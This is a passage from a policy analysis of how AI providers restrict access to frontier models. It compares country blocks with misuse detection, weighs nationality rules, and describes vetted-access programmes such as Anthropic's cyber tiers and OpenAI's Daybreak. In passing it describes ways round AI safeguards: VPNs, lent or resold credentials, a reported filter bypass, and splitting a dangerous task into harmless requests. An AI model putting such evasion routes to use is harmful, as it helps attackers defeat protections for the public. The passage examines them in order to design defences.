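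Actor-level rules also reduce privacy, because a company that judges users by their conduct has to examine what they write. Providers already do this to enforce their safety rules, so banning a state-linked user may require little extra monitoring. An ownership rule intrudes less on individuals, since it requires documents mostly from businesses.

### A comparison in numbers

In an invented example, a country has 1,000,000 would-be users, of whom 200 are malicious. A provider can block the whole country, or let everyone in and use a detector to find and ban malicious users.

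Suppose 20% of ordinary users and 70% of malicious ones evade the block. It then stops 60 malicious users and excludes about 800,000 ordinary ones. The detector catches half of the malicious users, but half of those come back, so it stops 50. It also wrongly bans 0.1% of ordinary users, or about 1,000 people.

The block therefore stops ten more malicious users and excludes about 799,000 more ordinary ones. It is the better choice only if stopping one more malicious user matters more than excluding about 80,000 ordinary users.

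Most of the detector's bans are mistakes, even though it looks far better in this comparison. Of the 1,100 accounts it initially bans, 1,000 belong to innocent people. Even a very accurate detector has this problem when malicious users are rare, which is why appeals matter so much. If the provider corrected nine out of ten mistakes, only about 100 people would stay wrongly banned.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them:

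| Change to the example | Malicious users the block stops | Malicious users the detector stops | Extra people excluded for each extra malicious user the block stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | About 80,000 |
| 2,000 users are malicious, not 200 | 600 | 500 | About 8,000 |
| The detector catches 20% of malicious users, not half | 60 | 20 | About 20,000 |
| 95% of malicious users evade the block, not 70% | 10 | 50 | The block stops fewer and excludes more |

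The last row may be the most realistic for professional hackers and propagandists, because many of those in the companies' threat reports used a VPN to get past a country block.

A provider can also use both methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the detector works equally well on people who evade the block, the two together stop 95 malicious users. Adding the block to an existing detector then excludes about 18,000 ordinary people for each extra malicious user it stops. That is much better for the block than the direct comparison, but it is still a lot of people to exclude to stop one ordinary propagandist.

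### One catastrophe

Some harms are so large that stopping one person could justify many exclusions. Suppose that one of the 200 would use the model to cause a disaster, and that this person is no better at evasion than the rest. The block has a 30% chance of stopping them, and the detector has a 25% chance. If each exclusion costs society $100, the block costs about $80 million more than the detector. The extra five percentage points are worth that cost if the disaster would do more than $1.6 billion of damage, as a deadly epidemic easily could.

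This calculation assumes that such a person is certainly among the users. If the chance is only 1%, the disaster has to cost $160 billion. If the person is skilled enough to have a 95% chance of evading the block, the detector is the better defence however large the disaster. The possibility of catastrophe is a good reason to accept more wrongful exclusions only if the rule is likely to stop the person who would cause it.

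### Skilled states, and the state as the target

Neither method does much against a capable intelligence service. Suppose that 20 of the 200 malicious users are skilled state operators. If 95% of them evade the block, it stops one. If the detector catches 10% of them and half of those return, it also stops one.

The comparison changes if the aim is to hold back the state itself or its AI industry. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users work for AI developers the state relies on, and that 70% of them evade the block. The block then stops 3,000 of them and excludes 264 other people for each one it stops, instead of many thousands. The detector may stop none, because their requests look like any other engineer's.

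A provider with this aim still has little reason to exclude students and shops. A rule against named developers and the companies they own could stop many of the same engineers while wrongly excluding far fewer people, if the provider could identify who employs them. The country block is better only to the extent that developers can use other companies to conceal their identity, or that the state can make ordinary citizens hand over their accounts.

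### Is it wrong to exclude people for their nationality?

Counting exclusions leaves out a moral objection to nationality rules. People don't choose where they are born, and a nationality rule excludes them because of what their government or some of their compatriots might do. It even applies to an exile who fled that government. An exclusion based on location is less personal, since it ends when someone moves away. Slack and GitHub say they apply sanctions by location, not nationality.

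The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no such limit. Okhodjaev points out that it applied directly to a Central Asian engineer working for an American company, although no government had made any decision about the engineer's country.

The order's defenders can reply that export controls already distinguish people by nationality, as in the deemed export rule for foreigners working in the United States. The reasoning isn't only prejudice, since a government can pressure its citizens abroad, for instance by threatening their relatives, and a foreigner has no general right to another country's most sensitive technology.

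That reply justifies some nationality rules, but not one that covers everything a frontier model can do. The deemed export rule applies only to controlled technology, so it doesn't restrict help with homework or a restaurant menu. It exempts permanent residents, and an employer can apply for a licence for a particular person. The US government also acts against employers that misuse such rules. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents.

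The precedent therefore best supports a nationality test for access to a model's most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, with a way for individuals to apply for an exception. A rule based on location avoids treating people differently because of their nationality, but it can exclude just as many people. The student in Tehran is barred under either rule, and she may have no practical way to move abroad.

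## Can access go only to users who have been vetted?

A provider can also restrict capabilities instead of customers. Under vetted access, it refuses the most dangerous requests from everyone except approved users but leaves the ordinary functions open to other customers. Anthropic still divides its strongest model this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks or limits risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users in both fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

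### The programmes in use

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders an early model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says that more than 40 other organisations also got access. The company promised up to $100 million of free usage. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them for the damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

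Anthropic and OpenAI also take applications. OpenAI began its programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026. By September, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The table summarises the current rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's guide to Daybreak.

| Programme | Who can take part | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
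|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, the applicant's security work, login security | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Also proof of professional testing work, and the organisation's word that it runs background checks | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack tools |
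| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use, plus a physical security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |

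Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses. It forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers, even for approved users.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was cruder. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices requested it, and that the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

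Nobody outside that group could use GPT-5.6, even to draft an email. The limit also covered Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Many customers therefore probably missed out on a lower price more than on a new ability. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, as an ordinary model with standard safeguards.

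### Why check the person as well as the request?

A filter that checks only the request can't always distinguish an attacker from a defender. A bank's security team might want a working attack to prove that its software needs repair, while a thief might want the same attack in order to use it. Knowing who is asking gives the provider more evidence for telling them apart.

Shah and colleagues propose reviewing both the applicant and the intended use. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit risky experiments to a review body, and the developer would later check that their requests matched it. The developer would also vet applicants with checks modeled on those banks use, asking for government ID, searching press coverage and lists of known terrorists, and looking at their past requests.

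Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors make a similar case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They would let a verified virologist use a model to study pathogens but keep the full safeguards in place for new anonymous accounts. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a user banned for trying to trick the model has to get past the checks again to regain access.

They would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model maliciously to cause significant harm. They favour this over government licences for AI developers, since good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. The presumption would give developers a reason to vet users carefully, but it could also make them turn away unfamiliar applicants with honest purposes, as banks do when they de-risk.

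However, a user's identity is only partial evidence of their intent. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty of verifying intent as an obstacle to vetted access in biology, along with shared credentials and faked identities.

### Design choices

Vetting an organisation is efficient because one approval can cover dozens of staff, and the employer can discipline anyone who misuses their access. But the AI company then relies on the employer to control who logs in. Anthropic limits this risk by capping the number of users in its higher tiers. If an organisation using its developer platform exceeds the cap, all the organisation's workspaces lose their special access until it complies. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers.

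Developers also have to choose between restricting a capability and restricting a whole model. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to restrict only the capability. A developer could give everyone the same model and check permission when someone tries to use a dangerous capability, which depends on noticing the dangerous request. Or it could give the public a version without that capability and keep the full version on a separate, secured service. This depends on removing the knowledge from the public version, and researchers dispute whether current methods do so.

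OpenAI gives vetted users separate cyber models as well as general models that refuse less. The separate models aren't necessarily more skilled. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

A provider can avoid some of the vetting by supplying only finished results. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), since August 2026 Mythos 5 has been available to scan business customers' own code on request and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't ask it to write an attack. A report of an unrepaired flaw would still help an attacker, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well Anthropic can keep customers from scanning other people's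 code.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests that a government or other operator of the most dangerous systems could let almost nobody use the model directly, but use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' networks as a service to them. A hospital could then learn where it was vulnerable without having to qualify as a skilled user.

Vetting also requires choosing who approves users. Companies can act quickly, but they judge applicants for their own products. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each system's access tier. Their scheme assigns a whole system to the highest tier that any one of its features requires, and reserves the top tier for vetted organisations and purposes. If a model's hacking ability put it in that tier, a school might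 also lose access to its help with essays. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos avoids this, as long as Fable's safeguards hold.

Approval also has to be provisional, because an honest applicant can change jobs or turn hostile. Shah and colleagues suggest watching for the signs that banks use, such as a sudden rise in activity, a new owner, or connections from high-risk places. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests and answers for 30 days by default to monitor them, though some customers with existing privacy agreements are exempt. So even a legitimate user doing confidential work, such as a bank testing its payment system, must usually let the AI company store a record of its weaknesses.

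### What vetting can and can't stop

The main advantage of vetted access is that the provider doesn't need to identify every hostile actor in advance. A new shell company wouldn't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, even if nobody had blacklisted it. To qualify without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and show evidence of recent work. An intelligence service could set up a firm that met these requirements, but that would take time and real staff.

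Vetting does much less to slow a rival AI developer, because these programmes leave ordinary programming help open to the public. Keeping a rival's engineers out requires a rule based on their employer or country.

Stolen and lent credentials are a more direct weakness. OpenAI requires approved individuals to log in with a physical key whose contents nobody can copy, which makes theft over the internet much harder. But the key's owner can still lend it or type in a friend's request. Resellers already recruit people to pass identity checks for others. OpenAI bans the resale of Daybreak access, but it has to detect resale to enforce the ban.

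This problem grows as the programme admits more users. Suppose one approved user in a thousand loses or lends their access each year. That would mean two cases a year among 2,000 users and 200 among 200,000. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, so the operators of a programme broad enough to serve them would have to assume that some attackers will get in.

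The model must also refuse everyone who hasn't been approved. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later, and Amazon soon reported the bypass that led to the June shutdown. Stricter filters make the public model safer but also block more legitimate work, so more defenders have to apply for approval.

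Even perfect filters would protect only a temporary lead. In the same June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders who are denied such tools can become increasingly exposed as attackers get similar ones elsewhere. Defenders may also struggle to use a head start because, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

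### Exclusion and capture

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone who is refused access can do about it. It fears that decisions about access will move from public debate to private dealings between AI companies and national security officials.

The first programmes favoured large organisations. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, sell security products, so smaller competitors without Mythos started at a disadvantage. US government agencies were not guaranteed access either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the US agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, lacked access to Mythos Preview while some other federal agencies were using it.

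In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI proposes to replace hand-picking with objective tests and to automate more of the checks. The company says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access for organisations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments, starting in the United States. Anthropic also has a programme for smaller American governments, but StateScoop notes that its credits cover publicly available models and that it is separate from Glasswing.

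OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region. Where it isn't available, a hospital's security team can't apply, even if it has the money and meets every technical requirement.

The partners that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. RUSI's claim that gatekeeping leaves out every country except the United States therefore goes too far as a description of Glasswing. But RUSI is right that this access was precarious, since the US government's order cut it off ten days later.

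Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint about published criteria. Its October rules detail the evidence applicants need for the Red Team tier. The rules are much weaker on recourse. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

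RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments could come to shape what AI companies offer, and to whom. Each company negotiates alone, and one that has just had a dispute with the US government has little power to refuse. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because giving the government early access can help them win public contracts. The GPT-5.6 release fits this concern. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

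RUSI proposes a shared standard that companies could cite when a government asked for more. It contrasts the US executive order of June 2026, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model for testing. A published standard would let outsiders see when a government had departed from the rules, though it wouldn't prevent political pressure.

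### Licensing in banking and biology

American law requires banks to form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. Shah and colleagues describe how some customers split their payments across days or accounts when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. The government then made the splitting itself a crime. AI users can similarly divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests, but AI companies can only respond by closing accounts.

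The best evidence of how well vetting works in practice is the experiment with firms that set up companies. Many of these firms were willing to serve strangers without proper identity checks. There are thousands of them, but only a handful of companies have the strongest AI models, so those companies should be much easier to supervise. The risk of poor vetting may grow as cloud firms and security vendors begin to sell vetted access to their own customers.

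Biology provides a closer parallel, because its controls also cover both the customer and the request. Most leading companies that make DNA to order check each order against lists of dangerous sequences, and US guidance recommends also confirming that the buyer is a legitimate scientist. Such controls can't reliably stop an approved insider. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job involved anthrax, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific review later found the laboratory evidence consistent with that conclusion but not decisive.

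A vial of anthrax is also easier to guard than access to a model, which thousands of people can use at once from anywhere. Research databases are more like models in this respect. Some let approved scientists run their programs on sensitive records inside a secure system, and release only results that have passed a risk check. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that this approach works at scale and keeps the data useful, though not yet for training large AI models. This is good evidence that honest users can work under close control, but much weaker evidence of how many dishonest users the control has stopped, since a would-be attacker who never applies leaves no record.
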